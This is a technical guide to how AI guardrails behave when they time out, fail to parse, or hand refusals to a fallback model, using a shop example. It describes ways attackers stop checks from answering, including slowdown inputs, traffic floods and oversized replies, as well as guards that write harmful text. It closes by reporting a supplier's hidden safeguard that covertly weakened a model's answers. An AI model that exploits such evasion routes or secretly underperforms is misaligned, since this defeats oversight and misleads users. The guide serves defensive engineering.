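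## Deciding what happens when a safety check does not answer

In the shop's listing, a message reaches the model unchecked whenever the input check times out. Many products do this by default, so a team can have this behaviour without having chosen it.

When a safety check returns no verdict, the software can let the request through, block it, hold it and retry the check, run a simpler check, or allow only actions that can do little harm. One system can use several of these options for different tasks.

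### What products do by default

Suppliers usually call safety checks "guardrails", and their defaults differ. Microsoft's filter for Azure OpenAI fails open, and a developer could easily miss the failure. In Microsoft's example, the response gives a normal reason for stopping, and the only sign of failure is an error in the "content_filter_results" field with the message "The contents are not filtered". A reply that passes the filter may carry no filter details at all, so software that looks only for signs of harmful content will treat an unfiltered reply the same as one that passed.

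Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* describes a similar default for Model Armor, which screens text going to and from Google's Gemini models. If Model Armor is unreachable or has an internal error, the request continues unscreened. The same happens if Model Armor does not operate in the region that handles the request, which could leave requests there unscreened for months.

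OpenAI's *Quickstart* for its guardrail library calls the default "Fail-Safe Mode". In this mode, if a check fails to run, the library returns the same value as for a check that found nothing wrong. Saltzer and Schroeder used "fail-safe" to mean nearly the opposite, so a developer who goes by the name alone could easily pick the wrong mode.

Gateways vary even more. The table shows their behaviour as described by Cloudflare's *Usage considerations*, LangWatch, TrueFoundry and the AISIX gateway manual's *Guardrail Behavior*. It also covers three checks that developers can plug into the LiteLLM gateway, based on LiteLLM's *Gray Swan Cygnal Guardrail* and *Vigil Guard* and on documentation from Fiddler, which supplies the third check.

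| Gateway or check | If the check gives no verdict | Settings and exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare | Blocks if the developer set any category of harm to "block" | Lets the request through if the categories are only set to "flag" |
| AISIX | Blocks | Let requests through by default before version 0.11.0 |
| LangWatch | Blocks, both before and after the model | Developers can choose to let traffic through |
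| TrueFoundry | Depends on the setting | "Enforce" blocks; "Enforce But Ignore On Error" and "Audit" let the request through |
| LiteLLM with Gray Swan | Lets the request through | Default time limit of 30 seconds |
| LiteLLM with Vigil Guard | Blocks | Has an optional fail-open mode |
| LiteLLM with Fiddler | Blocks if Fiddler is unreachable, but lets the request through if a detector inside Fiddler times out or fails | A separate setting for each kind of failure |

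Fiddler's pair of defaults is the easiest to misjudge. It blocks a request when the network connection between a gateway and its check fails, but lets the request through when a detector takes too long to read the message. Someone who looks only at the first setting would conclude that the system fails closed. But a customer can rarely cut that connection, and may well be able to write a message that takes the detector too long to read. Setting both defaults to block fixes this.

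The two other LiteLLM checks have opposite defaults, so replacing one with the other can accidentally reverse the shop's policy. An upgrade can do the same. AISIX changed its default from open to closed in version 0.11.0, which affected configuration files that omitted the setting. A later change extended the fail-open setting to AISIX's keyword and personal-data checks, so a forgotten "true" from years ago can start releasing content that the gateway cannot read. Teams should set this option explicitly for every check and review it at each upgrade.

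Several products also have a trial mode that records what a check would have blocked but lets everything through. TrueFoundry recommends starting in this mode, which makes sense for a new check that may raise false alarms. The team has to turn on blocking eventually, because the check provides no protection until then. Google Cloud's command for applying Model Armor to a whole project starts it in an inspect-only mode, so a team that runs the command and changes nothing else will only get a log.

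### The cost of failing open and failing closed

Suppose a service handles a million requests a day, 1% of them harmful, and its safety check gives no verdict on 0.1% of all requests, or 1,000 a day. The damage each policy does depends on what causes the faults.

| | Faults are random | Harmful inputs cause the faults |
|---|---|---|
| Failing open: harmful requests that go unchecked | 10 | Up to 1,000 |
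| Failing closed: innocent requests blocked | 990 | As few as none |
| Adding a second check with the same fault rate: requests still without a verdict | About 1 | 1,000, if the input defeats both checks |

Failing open does little damage when faults are random. A check that catches 90% of harmful requests would miss about 1,000 of the day's 10,000 even if it always answered, and failing open raises that to about 1,009. If harmful inputs cause all the faults, the number rises to about 1,900.

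When faults are random, failing closed blocks 99 innocent requests for every harmful one. That is worth doing only if letting a harmful request through does more than 99 times as much damage as turning away an innocent customer. For questions about opening hours it probably doesn't, so letting requests through is reasonable, especially as the model may still refuse a harmful one by itself. If the system can pay out money, a harmful request could easily do that much damage. When harmful inputs cause the faults, this trade-off mostly disappears, because nearly all the blocked requests are harmful.

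A team can estimate whether the faults are random by saving a sample of the requests that got no verdict and rerunning the check on them later, when it can take longer. If about 1% are harmful, the faults look random. If 40% are harmful, something about harmful requests is causing the faults, and the team should fail closed while it finds out what.

The 1,000 could also grow, because an attacker who finds a reliable way to stop the check from answering can use it on every harmful request. If the check failed to answer on all 10,000 harmful requests, the share of requests without a verdict would rise from 0.1% to about 1.1%, so that share needs its own alarm.

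Failing closed can hide this signal. AISIX marks a request as "blocked" whether the check found something harmful or never answered, and a separate label gives the type of error. A team that counts only blocks could mistake an outage for a wave of abuse. When AISIX fails open, it records the reason on the request. That request can still be blocked later, for example if the input check failed but the output check stopped the reply. The customer then saw nothing harmful, but the model received an unchecked message.

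The bottom row of the table assumes that the second check looks for the same harms as the first, so either verdict is enough. Two checks built on the same model or running on the same machines are likely to fail together, so the second adds little. When checks look for different harms, a request needs a verdict from each of them. With three independent checks, each with a 0.1% fault rate, about 3,000 requests a day will lack at least one verdict. tianpan.co's *Your Guardrail Is a Model Too* (2026), a post on an engineering blog, recommends running such checks at the same time so that customers wait only for the slowest. This saves time but does not reduce the number of missing verdicts.

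A full outage of the check needs a separate decision. In one hour, the service would handle about 42,000 requests without a check. About 420 of them would be harmful at the usual rate, and more if attackers noticed the outage. Failing open for that long is hard to justify, but failing closed shuts the service down. A rule that works for scattered timeouts may therefore need to change after a few minutes of continuous failure, for instance to allow only a short list of harmless actions.

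### Inputs that slow a check down

If a safety check has a time limit, an attacker can keep it from answering by slowing it down enough. How long a model takes depends partly on the text it receives. In *Sponge Examples* (2021), Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues made language models take about 30 times as long in many cases, and one attack raised the response time of Microsoft's translation service from a millisecond to six seconds. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, can be slowed further. *OverThink* (2025) measured slowdowns of up to 46 times. Safety checks that write an analysis before giving a verdict, like those that Zhou and colleagues attacked, have the same weakness.

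A time limit caps how much of the check's capacity one message can use. Cloudflare's check typically adds about half a second to a request. Suppose the shop's check also takes half a second and has a five-second limit. A message that runs to the limit takes as much of the check's time as ten ordinary messages. If 1% of messages do this, they use about 9% of the check's working time, or 23% with two retries each. With a 30-second limit, the default for Gray Swan's check, they would use 38% even without retries.

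When the gateway stops waiting for a check, it should also cancel the check's work, because the time limit saves capacity only if that work stops.

Limiting message length before the check runs makes timeouts less likely. Cloudflare splits long text into pieces and sends each piece to the check separately, so one long message can create many checks. A team can choose the longest message it will accept, measure how long the check takes on a message of that length at a busy time, and set the time limit comfortably above that. Honest customers will then rarely cause a timeout. Without a length limit, a customer who pastes in a long email exchange can cause a timeout and look just like an attacker.

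An attacker may be able to trigger whatever the system does on a timeout just by sending enough ordinary messages. According to tianpan.co, teams often give a check only a fraction of the main model's capacity, so the check fills up first in a traffic spike. The check needs its own capacity, sized for the busiest traffic that the model behind it can handle. It also helps to limit each customer by the checking time they use, because a limit of 20 messages an hour treats a message that takes half a second to check the same as one that takes five seconds.

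### Trying again or using a simpler check

Holding a request and retrying the check suits brief, random faults. In the million-request example, one retry would cut 1,000 missing verdicts to about one, provided each attempt fails independently. The customer waits a little longer, with no loss of protection. If the text itself causes the fault, the retry fails too and uses more of the check's time. One retry is usually enough, and the original time limit should cover both attempts.

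How long to hold a request depends on the type of request. A customer watching a chat window will wait only a few seconds. The shop can hold a refund request for an hour, which gives it time to restore a broken check, so holding the request is better than blocking it.

A simpler check can take over when the main one fails. AISIX's keyword and personal-data checks run inside the gateway without calling an outside service, so they keep working when a supplier's check is down. They are also less likely to share a fault with a check built on a language model. Cisco's gateway uses a simpler check in normal operation, comparing a reply with fixed patterns as it is written instead of asking a language model to judge each piece.

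Pattern checks miss harmful requests in unfamiliar wording. If passing one gave a request all the usual permissions, an attacker would have a reason to disable the main check. The shop can let a pattern check block requests but treat a pass as permission for low-risk actions only. A customer whose message passed only the keyword check could get an answer about delivery times, but a refund would wait for the main check.

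### Allowing only harmless actions

Some systems cannot safely stop completely. *AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) proposes a design for robots that take their plans from a language model. An operator signs a description of the mission, such as delivering medicine to a certain nurse's station. A gate compares every action the model proposes with the signed mission, and a separate safety check looks for physical danger. The robot acts only if the action passes both checks.

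The gate fails closed for ordinary actions. It rejects an action if the mission has expired, a field is missing, the gate's information about the robot is out of date, or its own software has an error. But a robot that freezes while gripping something could hurt someone, so the design allows a small set of pre-approved emergency actions, such as stopping, releasing dangerous force, returning to a marked safe position and asking a person for help.

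Each emergency action needs narrow conditions, or an attacker can exploit it. In one early run, the policy let the robot return to base without requiring that its battery be low. The gate accepted a return it should have refused, then rejected the same action once the researchers added the condition. Even stopping can be exploited, since an attacker could keep a robot idle with a stream of false warnings.

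In 240 attack trials with two language models, the models followed a planted instruction 109 times, and the gate rejected all 109 resulting actions. The trials are good evidence that the gate's rules work, but they did not test an outage. Chepuri and Srivastava's security proofs also exclude flooding and power failure.

Two features of the design would help the shop. Most of the gate's rules are simple comparisons, such as whether a room is on the approved list or a speed is below the limit, so an attacker can't slow them down by rewording a message. The robot also needs the gate's approval before it can act, so a crashed gate stops it. A system that acts unless a check blocks it would carry on. OpenAI's default has this flaw because a check that failed to run looks the same as one that found no problem. The shop would get the same protection as the robot if its refund tool paid only after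 a completed check.

While the check is down, the shop's assistant could show the published refund policy, give the delivery status of the signed-in customer's order and save refund requests as pending. The software can do all three with fixed text and no model. Pending requests need a cap per customer, because otherwise someone could flood the clerk with them.

### Replies that appear before the check has finished

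Many chatbots stream their replies, showing the text piece by piece as the model writes it. People like this because they wait less. In a comparison reported in NVIDIA's *Working with Streaming Output*, streaming cut the average wait for the first piece of text by 85%. With streaming, the safety check has to run on each piece either before the customer sees it or afterwards.

Amazon's Bedrock and Azure OpenAI both hold text until they have checked it, unless the developer chooses a faster mode. In Bedrock's faster mode, customers see text immediately and the service blocks only what comes after the check finds a problem, according to AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content*. This mode cannot mask personal details. Microsoft promises in *Content streaming* to send a warning within about 1,000 characters of the offending text, and advises developers to remove what is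 already on the screen. A thousand characters is roughly 170 words of English, longer than many customer service replies, so the customer may have read the whole message before the warning arrives.

Other products show text before the check finishes once a developer turns on streaming. NVIDIA's guardrail toolkit and OpenAI's library both do this by default, though OpenAI's *Streaming vs Blocking* recommends streaming only for low-risk applications where speed matters. Portkey's gateway sends the entire reply and an end marker before it runs the output check. It then sends the verdict as an extra piece, which an application never receives if it stops listening at the end marker.

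How Cloudflare handles the output check depends on which of its web addresses the application uses. At one address, it holds the full reply, checks it and delivers it all at once. At the other, it streams the reply and records the verdict without acting on it. A developer who switches addresses could lose the output check without changing any safety setting.

Showing text before checking it amounts to failing open briefly on every reply, even when the check is working. If the check then stops responding, a fail-closed setting can only block the text that hasn't been shown yet.

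The gateway needs memory to hold the text, so it can hold only a limited amount. Some AISIX checks let developers set this limit, which defaults to 262,144 bytes, far more than a normal reply. AISIX blocks replies that exceed the limit by default. Developers can choose to release them instead, but AISIX does not record the release as a bypass, so an attacker who got the model to write an enormous reply could avoid the check without appearing in the bypass count. Developers can prevent this by keeping the default of blocking these replies and capping reply length.

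A system can delay actions even while it streams text. Cisco's gateway, for example, can stream a reply while holding back any tool requests until the stream has ended. The shop could likewise stream its answers about opening hours but hold each refund, and the message confirming it, until every check has finished.

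## Handling text that a check cannot read

A safety check can respond promptly and still give no usable verdict. It may fail to parse its input, for example because a customer uploaded a damaged PDF. It may return its verdict in a format the gateway cannot read. The input may also exceed the check's length limit, so part of it goes unchecked.

Ordinary code can easily treat any of these faults as a pass. Suppose the shop's gateway searches the check's reply for the word "unsafe" and lets the message through if the word is missing. This works as long as the check always replies "safe" or "unsafe", but an empty reply, an error message and a verdict cut off after two letters would all count as safe because they also lack the word. Searching for "safe" is worse, because the search also matches "unsafe".

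Unreadable and overlong files can both lead a system to treat unchecked text as safe. If the document reader fails on a PDF and passes on a blank page, the check finds nothing harmful, and the model may then open the original file. If the check examines only the first ten pages of a forty-page file, the gateway may apply the result to all forty. Tests rarely reveal this mistake because programmers mostly test with short, readable files.

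### How often language models give unusable verdicts

Researchers who use language models as classifiers have to count the answers they cannot score, and the rates vary widely. In *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026), models classified software packages and answered in JSON. One small model gave 72 invalid answers and 65,222 valid ones, so 0.11% were invalid. In *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026), models judged responsibility and blame by choosing one of four labels, and 1.51% of their outputs contained no readable label. Claude Haiku 4.5 always gave a readable label, while GPT-5 nano gave one between 97.11% and 100% of the time on the blame task, depending on the style of the instructions.

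Neither study involved safety checks, but at those rates a shop with 10,000 messages a day would get between 11 and 151 unusable verdicts.

Some guard models, which developers train to classify text as safe or unsafe, sometimes answer the text instead. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten guards on 1,445 prompts, about two thirds of them harmful. Two of the guards had this problem, NVIDIA's Nemotron-Safety-8B in 13.6% of its responses and IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B in 11.1%. In one case, a guard acted as a customer service agent and asked for an order number. In others, a guard wrote the harmful material that it should have blocked. The percentages are approximate because Young found these replies with software that looked for long, conversational text, and checked only a sample by hand. They also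 come mostly from attack prompts and may not match the rate for ordinary customers.

The wording around the prompt also affects how often a check's output is unreadable. When Young tried seven instruction templates, the software could not parse 13–21% of Nemotron's outputs. *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models* (2026) found that invalid outputs were more common in smaller models and when researchers left out the chat template, the formatting that a model learned to expect around each message. The invalid outputs included labels outside the permitted set, ambiguous answers, blanks and replies that stopped halfway. A gateway update that changes the template could therefore lead to many missing verdicts. The shop should lock the template in its settings and rerun a set of test messages after every update.

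Researchers often exclude invalid outputs before calculating accuracy, so published scores can hide this problem. If a guard gives no readable verdict on 10% of messages and is right in 95% of its readable verdicts, it is right on only 85.5% of all messages. A team choosing a guard needs to know both its accuracy on readable verdicts and how often it fails to give one.

### A verdict with three values

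If a check's result is stored in a yes-or-no field called "harmful", the programmer has to record an inconclusive check as one of the two answers, and often chooses "no". The field should have three values: safe, unsafe and none, where "none" means the check reached no conclusion.

The verdict should start as none, and the software should change it to safe or unsafe only when the check's whole reply matches the agreed label for that verdict. A blank reply, two labels at once or an answer with extra text leaves it at none. The system then does whatever the team has chosen for a missing verdict, as it would after a timeout. In many programming languages, the developer can have the compiler report an error if any code handles only two of the three values.

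Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, makes a similar distinction. It runs certain commands without asking because they only read information. According to Anthropic's documentation, a command that Claude Code can only partly interpret loses this exemption, and the user has to approve it first.

Each "none" should include a reason, because who can fix the problem depends on its cause. A customer can replace an unreadable receipt, but only the shop's engineers can repair a check that returns garbled verdicts.

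When a check splits a long document into pieces, the document counts as unsafe if any piece is judged unsafe, counts as safe only if every piece is judged safe, and otherwise has no verdict. Splitting makes missing verdicts more likely. If each piece has a 1.51% chance of getting no readable verdict, a ten-piece document has a 14% chance of lacking at least one. Retrying each failed piece once cuts this to about 0.2% if the faults are random.

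The gateway should keep only the guard's label and never pass its other text to customers or to another model. Young points out that otherwise, a guard that answers a harmful prompt becomes a source of harmful material.

A check can also fail to read its own rules. Anthropic's *Changelog* for April 2026 describes a fault in which certain names in a permission rule made Claude Code silently ignore the whole settings file. Anthropic fixed the fault and, in the same month, added a warning to one version of the product for settings files that fail to parse. It also gave administrators an option that stops Claude Code from starting if it cannot fetch their current rules. The shop's refund tool should likewise not start without a readable refund limit.

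### Fixed formats and their limits

Many suppliers let developers restrict a model's output to a fixed format. As the model writes, the software blocks any continuation that would break the format. A guard that can write only "safe" or "unsafe" cannot produce a conversational reply instead.

Restricting the guard's output to two labels makes its verdict readable, but the verdict may still be wrong. A guard that would have answered the prompt instead of classifying it must output one of the labels, and its choice may be little better than a guess. The format should therefore include a third label for text that the guard cannot classify. The guard may still fail to use that label when it should, so the team needs to test the guard on unreadable and unfamiliar text.

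The gateway must still check the result, because a fixed format can fail too. Anthropic fixed a bug in Claude Code that made structured output fail about half the time when a developer used several formats. Replies can also hit a length limit before they are complete, though this is less likely with a short label and no explanation.

Some software repairs malformed output, for example by adding a missing bracket. The study of software packages allowed for such errors, which is reasonable when a wrong guess affects one entry in a dataset. A safety check needs a stricter rule. The gateway can accept a repaired "unsafe" verdict, but it should treat a repaired "safe" as no verdict.

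A check should also report its verdict in only one way. Anthropic fixed another fault in which Claude Code did not correctly block an action when a developer's own check printed a structured message and also returned the code for "block". If a check has to report in two ways and the verdicts disagree, the software should follow the stricter one.

### Rejecting what the software does not fully understand

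The rule of rejecting any input that the software cannot fully interpret comes from language-theoretic security, or LangSec. In *Security Applications of Formal Language Theory*, Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues (2011) applied the mathematics of grammars to input checking. According to LangSec's home page, *The Tower of Babel*, developers should define all valid inputs as a formal language, which is a set of messages that follow exact rules. The code that receives input should then act as a recogniser for that language, accepting messages that follow the rules and rejecting all others.

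*Curing the Vulnerable Parser* (Bratus, Hermerschmidt and colleagues, 2017) recommends that the recogniser should finish checking the whole input before any other code uses part of it. Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL, shows why. The library used a length stated inside a message without comparing it with the message's actual length, and sent back private data from its memory. Checking that the two lengths agreed would have prevented this.

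Developers should also make the program accept only the inputs it needs. A refund request in the shop needs an order number, an amount and a reason from a short list. The refund tool should reject a request with a missing field, an extra field or an amount that is not a plain number.

Bratus and colleagues warn against trying to make bad input safe by removing the suspicious parts. A filter in Internet Explorer 8 rewrote web pages to stop one kind of attack, but made some safe pages vulnerable. Safety depends on the whole input, so rejecting bad input is more reliable than editing it.

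These rules suit tool requests, verdicts and settings, which can have exact formats. They cannot identify harmful customer messages, because no grammar separates harmful sentences from harmless ones. A request can also be harmful even when its format is valid. Bratus and colleagues cite the DAO, an organisation that ran on programs on the Ethereum blockchain. The program that emptied its funds was valid, and the system accepted it. The shop therefore needs limits on what a valid request can do, such as its £50 limit on automatic refunds.

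A language model used as a check may also return "safe" for text that it has not understood. Young tested the guards only in English, so the results don't show how well they handle messages in Polish. The shop can list the languages in which it has tested its check and allow only low-risk actions for messages in other languages. Even in English, the study's most accurate guard classified only 33.8% of 145 new prompts correctly, compared with 91.0% of prompts from public datasets. A three-valued verdict would not catch these errors, because it only helps when the check gives no answer.

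### One parser for the check and the action

A check can read an input in full and still fail if the component that acts on the input reads it differently. In 2025, GitHub Security Lab reported such a flaw in ruby-saml, a library that lets people log in to many services with one account. The library read the same login message with two parsers, which could produce different results. An attacker could exploit the difference to make the library check a genuine signature and then accept an identity that the signature did not cover. According to the vulnerability database GCVE (2025), versions 1.12.4 and 1.18.0 fixed the flaw.

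The shop could have the same problem if its permission check and its refund tool each parse the model's refund request. If the request contained two amounts, the check might read one and the tool the other. To prevent this, the software should parse the request once, reject it if any field appears twice, and give the check and the tool only the parsed values.

Uploaded files need similar care. Bratus and colleagues advise checking input before any transformation, because the transformation can itself be dangerous. A short XML document, for example, can contain instructions that expand it to gigabytes before the software has checked it. But a check that reads text cannot judge a PDF until it has been converted to text. The shop can therefore check the file's type and size first, convert it in an isolated process with limits on time and memory, and then run the safety check on the resulting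 text. The model should receive exactly that text and have no access to the original file. If a later step translates or decodes the text, the check has to run again on the result.

### What it costs to tolerate malformed input

Internet engineers long followed a "robustness principle", which held that software should be strict in what it sends and tolerant in what it receives. In *Maintaining Robust Protocols*, written for the Internet Architecture Board, Thomson and Schinazi (2023) argue that silently accepting faulty messages causes problems that grow over time. Developers have little reason to fix faulty messages that are always accepted, and other developers then have to support the same faults. For example, some web servers dropped a TLS connection if the browser's opening message ended with an empty extension. Browser makers had to arrange their messages to avoid this, just as they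 had to retry with older TLS versions when servers rejected newer ones.

Thomson and Schinazi recommend "virtuous intolerance", in which software treats an unspecified condition as a fatal error so that the fault gets attention. If the shop's gateway accepts "Safe!", "probably safe" and "no issues" as passes, its engineers may never learn that the check has stopped following its format, and eventually nobody will know which replies count as a pass.

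Strict error handling can also do too much damage. Internet networks exchange routes through BGP, whose standard once required them to reset a connection after one invalid update. Many networks discarded only the affected route instead, and a later standard adopted this practice with precise rules. Similarly, the shop can hold a refund that depends on an unreadable receipt while still answering the customer's question about delivery.

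The Internet Architecture Board did not approve the document unanimously, because some engineers doubted that the advice always applies. Thomson and Schinazi limit it to software that people can update. The shop can repair its own gateway but not a customer's scanner, so it should be strict about verdicts and tool requests but make it easy for customers to resend a file.

### Length limits are security settings

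Developers limit how much text a check examines because checking long inputs takes time and money. Whether the limit is safe depends on how the system handles inputs that exceed it. SC Media's *Claude Code vulnerable to prompt injection due to subcommand limit* reported that Claude Code asked the user for permission to run commands over a length limit, even when a deny rule should have blocked them. Anthropic's release notes for April 2026 list several fixes for deny rules that had weakened in this way.

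Adversa AI, the security firm that found the flaw, argues that security checks and product features compete for the same computing resources. Adversa sells AI security services, but the competition it describes is real. A developer who lowers a limit to make a product faster may not realise that this also changes which actions the product blocks, so any change to such a limit should go through the same review as a change to the permission rules.

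When a detailed analysis reaches its limit, the software should keep the strictest answer it has found so far. Simple deny rules take little computation, so they can run first, and no later step should change a denial into a request for approval. If no rule has given an answer, there is no verdict.

The model should never receive text that the check has not examined. Unexamined text can get through unnoticed when the shop switches to a model that accepts longer inputs but keeps the old check. The gateway can reject text above the check's limit, or split it into pieces that overlap enough for a harmful sentence at a boundary to appear whole in at least one of them. The gateway should measure length in the same units as the check. Language models count tokens, which are words or parts of words, and the same number of characters can produce far more tokens in one language than in another. A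 gateway that counts only characters could send the check more text than it can read.

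## Passing a request to another model

Unlike a safety check timing out, a refusal means that a model or a safety check has evaluated the request and declined it. Many systems then pass the request to a fallback model. This is reasonable because checks often refuse harmless requests and most customers would rather have a slightly worse answer than none. The risk depends on which model receives the request, what it can do, and whether the person who wrote the request can influence the choice of model.

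### How Anthropic hands over a refused request

Several Claude models run alongside classifiers that can stop the main model from responding. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a guide for developers, lists five categories of refusal: cyber harm, biological harm, help with building competing AI models, attempts to extract the model's reasoning, and other harms. A few refusals have no category.

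If a developer has turned on the default fallback, Anthropic's servers rerun a refused request on the model the company recommends for that category of refusal. If it recommends none, as with attempts to extract reasoning, the refusal stands. Refusals in this category usually happen because an instruction asks the model to write its private reasoning into the reply, so Anthropic tells developers to change the instruction.

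Developers can instead name up to three fallback models from a permitted list. For Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, Anthropic's *Fallback credit* lists two permitted models, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. Developers who write the retry by hand can send the request to any model, but they have a small financial reason to choose a permitted one. Suppliers store the processed beginning of a long conversation so that they can charge less for reading it again, but a second model has to process that text from scratch. Anthropic refunds the extra cost if the retry goes to a permitted model within five minutes.

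Only a classifier's refusal triggers the hand-over. If the requested model is overloaded or fails, the developer gets an error. An attacker who floods the first model therefore can't use this feature to move other customers onto a different one.

The response includes the name of the model that wrote it and a marker showing where and why one model handed over to the other. The online shop's gateway can copy this marker into the label that the shop's refund tool reads.

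If the fallback model is overloaded or over its rate limit, Anthropic returns the original refusal, sometimes with the name of a model to try directly. Failing closed is the safer choice, but someone who provokes enough refusals can use up the fallback model's capacity. Anthropic advises developers to buy enough capacity for the refusals they expect. The shop should also limit how many of each customer's refused messages go to the fallback model.

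After a fallback, later turns of the conversation go straight to the fallback model for about an hour. Anthropic does this to save money, because the first model would probably refuse again on every turn. These later replies carry no hand-over marker, since no model refused on those turns. If a customer writes that a leaking kettle caused a chemical burn, and this trips the biology classifier, the next ten replies may all come from the fallback model with only one marker among them. The shop can count the fallback model's replies correctly from its log of which model wrote each reply.

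A classifier can also stop a model halfway through a reply. If the reply is streaming, the fallback model continues from the text already shown, so the customer reads one message written by two models. If it is not streaming, Anthropic drops the unfinished text and the fallback model starts afresh. This is cleaner because the second model doesn't build on the interrupted text. Unfinished actions need more care. Anthropic tells developers to discard partial output and any request for one of their own tools that the first model wrote before the hand-over, which in the shop includes a half-approved refund.

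Some requests never reach the fallback because the developer set it up in only one place. The setting does not carry over to model calls that a tool makes while running, and error-handling code often resends a request without the setting. Anthropic suggests recording every refusal and every reply from a fallback model, then raising an alarm when the gap between the two counts grows.

The defaults also differ between products. According to the *System Card* (2026), Anthropic's safety report on Fable 5, the web and mobile apps switch to an Opus model automatically and tell the user. Developers who call the model directly get a refusal unless they opt in to the fallback.

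### When a less capable model is a safe fallback

Anthropic's hand-over from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 works because some harms require skill. Fable 5 is far better than Opus 4.8 at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. When the classifiers send a hacking request to Opus 4.8, the user gets roughly that model's ability. Anthropic found that Fable 5 with its safeguards scored about the same as Opus 4.8 on cyber tests. Similarly, in biology, a student asking about viruses still gets a decent explanation, while someone trying to design a virus loses the stronger model's help.

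Passing a blocked request to a second model withholds only what that model cannot do. In June 2026, Amazon researchers reported a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that many less capable models, including Opus 4.8, could identify the same ones. Anthropic argues that the tasks were routine defensive work, which its classifiers block only as a safety margin. That may well be right, but it also means that passing those tasks to Opus 4.8 makes little difference to what an attacker can learn. A team that relies on the second model being less capable has to measure the difference for each kind of harm, and again when either model changes. Between June and August, Anthropic changed its own fallback for biology requests from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5.

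Other harms require hardly any skill. A small model can write a threatening letter or a convincing scam email, and it can approve a fraudulent refund as easily as a large one. For these harms, the fallback should be a fixed message or a model that the team has tested on such requests and given no tools.

Conversations about emotional distress may need a more careful model, which can be the more capable one. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said the service had begun moving sensitive conversations to a reasoning model or a version of GPT-5 designed for them (quoted in Willison, 2025). But the newest model is not always the best choice. Anthropic reported that Fable 5's underlying model had become worse in some respects at responding to users who discussed suicide and self-harm. The company says it largely dealt with this by changing the instructions in its chat app.

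### OpenAI's extra checks and the faster model

In early 2026, OpenAI's coding agent Codex had a hand-over much like Anthropic's. *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (2026), a personal blog post, describes how classifiers sent suspicious hacking requests to GPT-5.2, a model with weaker cyber skills, and users saw a notice about the switch.

When a request to GPT-5.6 looked risky, OpenAI's system held the reply and ran another automated check. If the reply passed, it continued; otherwise, the user saw a message that the content could not be shown. OpenAI also offered some waiting users a button that retried the request on GPT-5.6 Luna, the fastest and least capable of the three models in the family. The company promised that the button would never switch models silently.

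OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) says the offer is meant to reduce friction. The safeguards on Sol, the strongest of the three, blocked about ten times as much potentially harmful cyber activity as those on earlier models, but they inevitably caught a larger number of honest users too.

OpenAI's design differed from Anthropic's in that Luna did not use the additional check. Someone whose request had just looked risky could therefore switch to a model with one fewer check. OpenAI says that its usage policies and other safeguards still applied, and it matched the safeguards to each model's capabilities. It also offered Luna as a separate model, so the button gave an attacker little that choosing Luna from a menu would not. But OpenAI treated all three models as having "High" capability in both cybersecurity and biology, so the protection cannot depend only on Luna being less capable. Offering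 Luna is safe only if its remaining safeguards are good enough for the requests that Sol's check flags as suspicious. A later version of OpenAI's help page, *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*, still describes the checks but no longer mentions a faster model.

If an account sent many risky requests, the extra check could run on every request from that account to Sol or Terra, the middle model, including requests unrelated to biology or hacking. The checks stopped after a period without more risky requests.

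Developers who call OpenAI's models directly get an error instead of a fallback. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* warns that the company may suspend a whole organisation's access to the model after enough suspicious traffic. If the developer sends a stable, anonymous identifier for each end user, OpenAI may suspend only the user responsible. The shop should send these identifiers, since otherwise one customer's requests could leave every other customer without the assistant.

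By September 2026, OpenAI had another option that avoids switching models. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes training GPT-6 Astra so that it can refuse a broader range of requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high-risk. This leaves no second model to secure, but the protection depends on accurate flags. An attacker with a new account starts without a flag, and an honest researcher may be flagged by mistake.

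### Hidden and visible safeguards

Anthropic first released Fable 5 with one safeguard that users could not see. The model openly passed requests about hacking and biology to Opus 4.8, but when asked about developing the most advanced language models, such as building the systems that train them, it kept answering itself, less effectively. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the original passage from the system card, which lists three possible methods: altering the prompt, adjusting the model's internal activity as it writes, and changing its behaviour with a small amount of extra training. Anthropic estimated that the hidden safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, mostly from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

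Anthropic said it restricted these requests because it worried about speeding up other developers who might build equally dangerous systems without comparable safeguards. It said it hid the restriction because its terms already banned using Claude to build competing models, and it wanted to enforce that ban against people who would ignore it.

Anthropic hid the restriction to release the model sooner. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the company's explanation that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. A hidden safeguard can cover a narrower set of requests and produce very few false positives.

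Both Anthropic's critics and people who normally agree with it on safety reacted with hostility. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported that Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the policy "appalling" and anti-science. Dean Ball, a former White House technology adviser, thought it strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety as an excuse for monopoly. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic would use its best model for AI research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same.

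Anthropic reversed the decision within two days of the release. It apologised, said it had made "the wrong tradeoff", and began sending these requests to Opus 4.8 with a notice each time. It also warned that users might see more false positives. Willison welcomed the change, which ended the secrecy, but would have preferred the company to drop the restriction entirely.

An attacker who learns of every refusal can keep rewording a request until the refusals stop, so there is some reason to keep the limit secret. But a hidden limit also defeats the developer's own monitoring. The log records the usual model and a normal response, and a deliberately weakened answer looks the same as an ordinary mistake. An engineer might spend a week debugging code that the model had deliberately written badly. Pandey and Singh consider this kind of silent failure the most dangerous, though here the supplier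 causes it. The limit might not have stayed secret anyway, because a determined user can compare the model's answers with those of other models.

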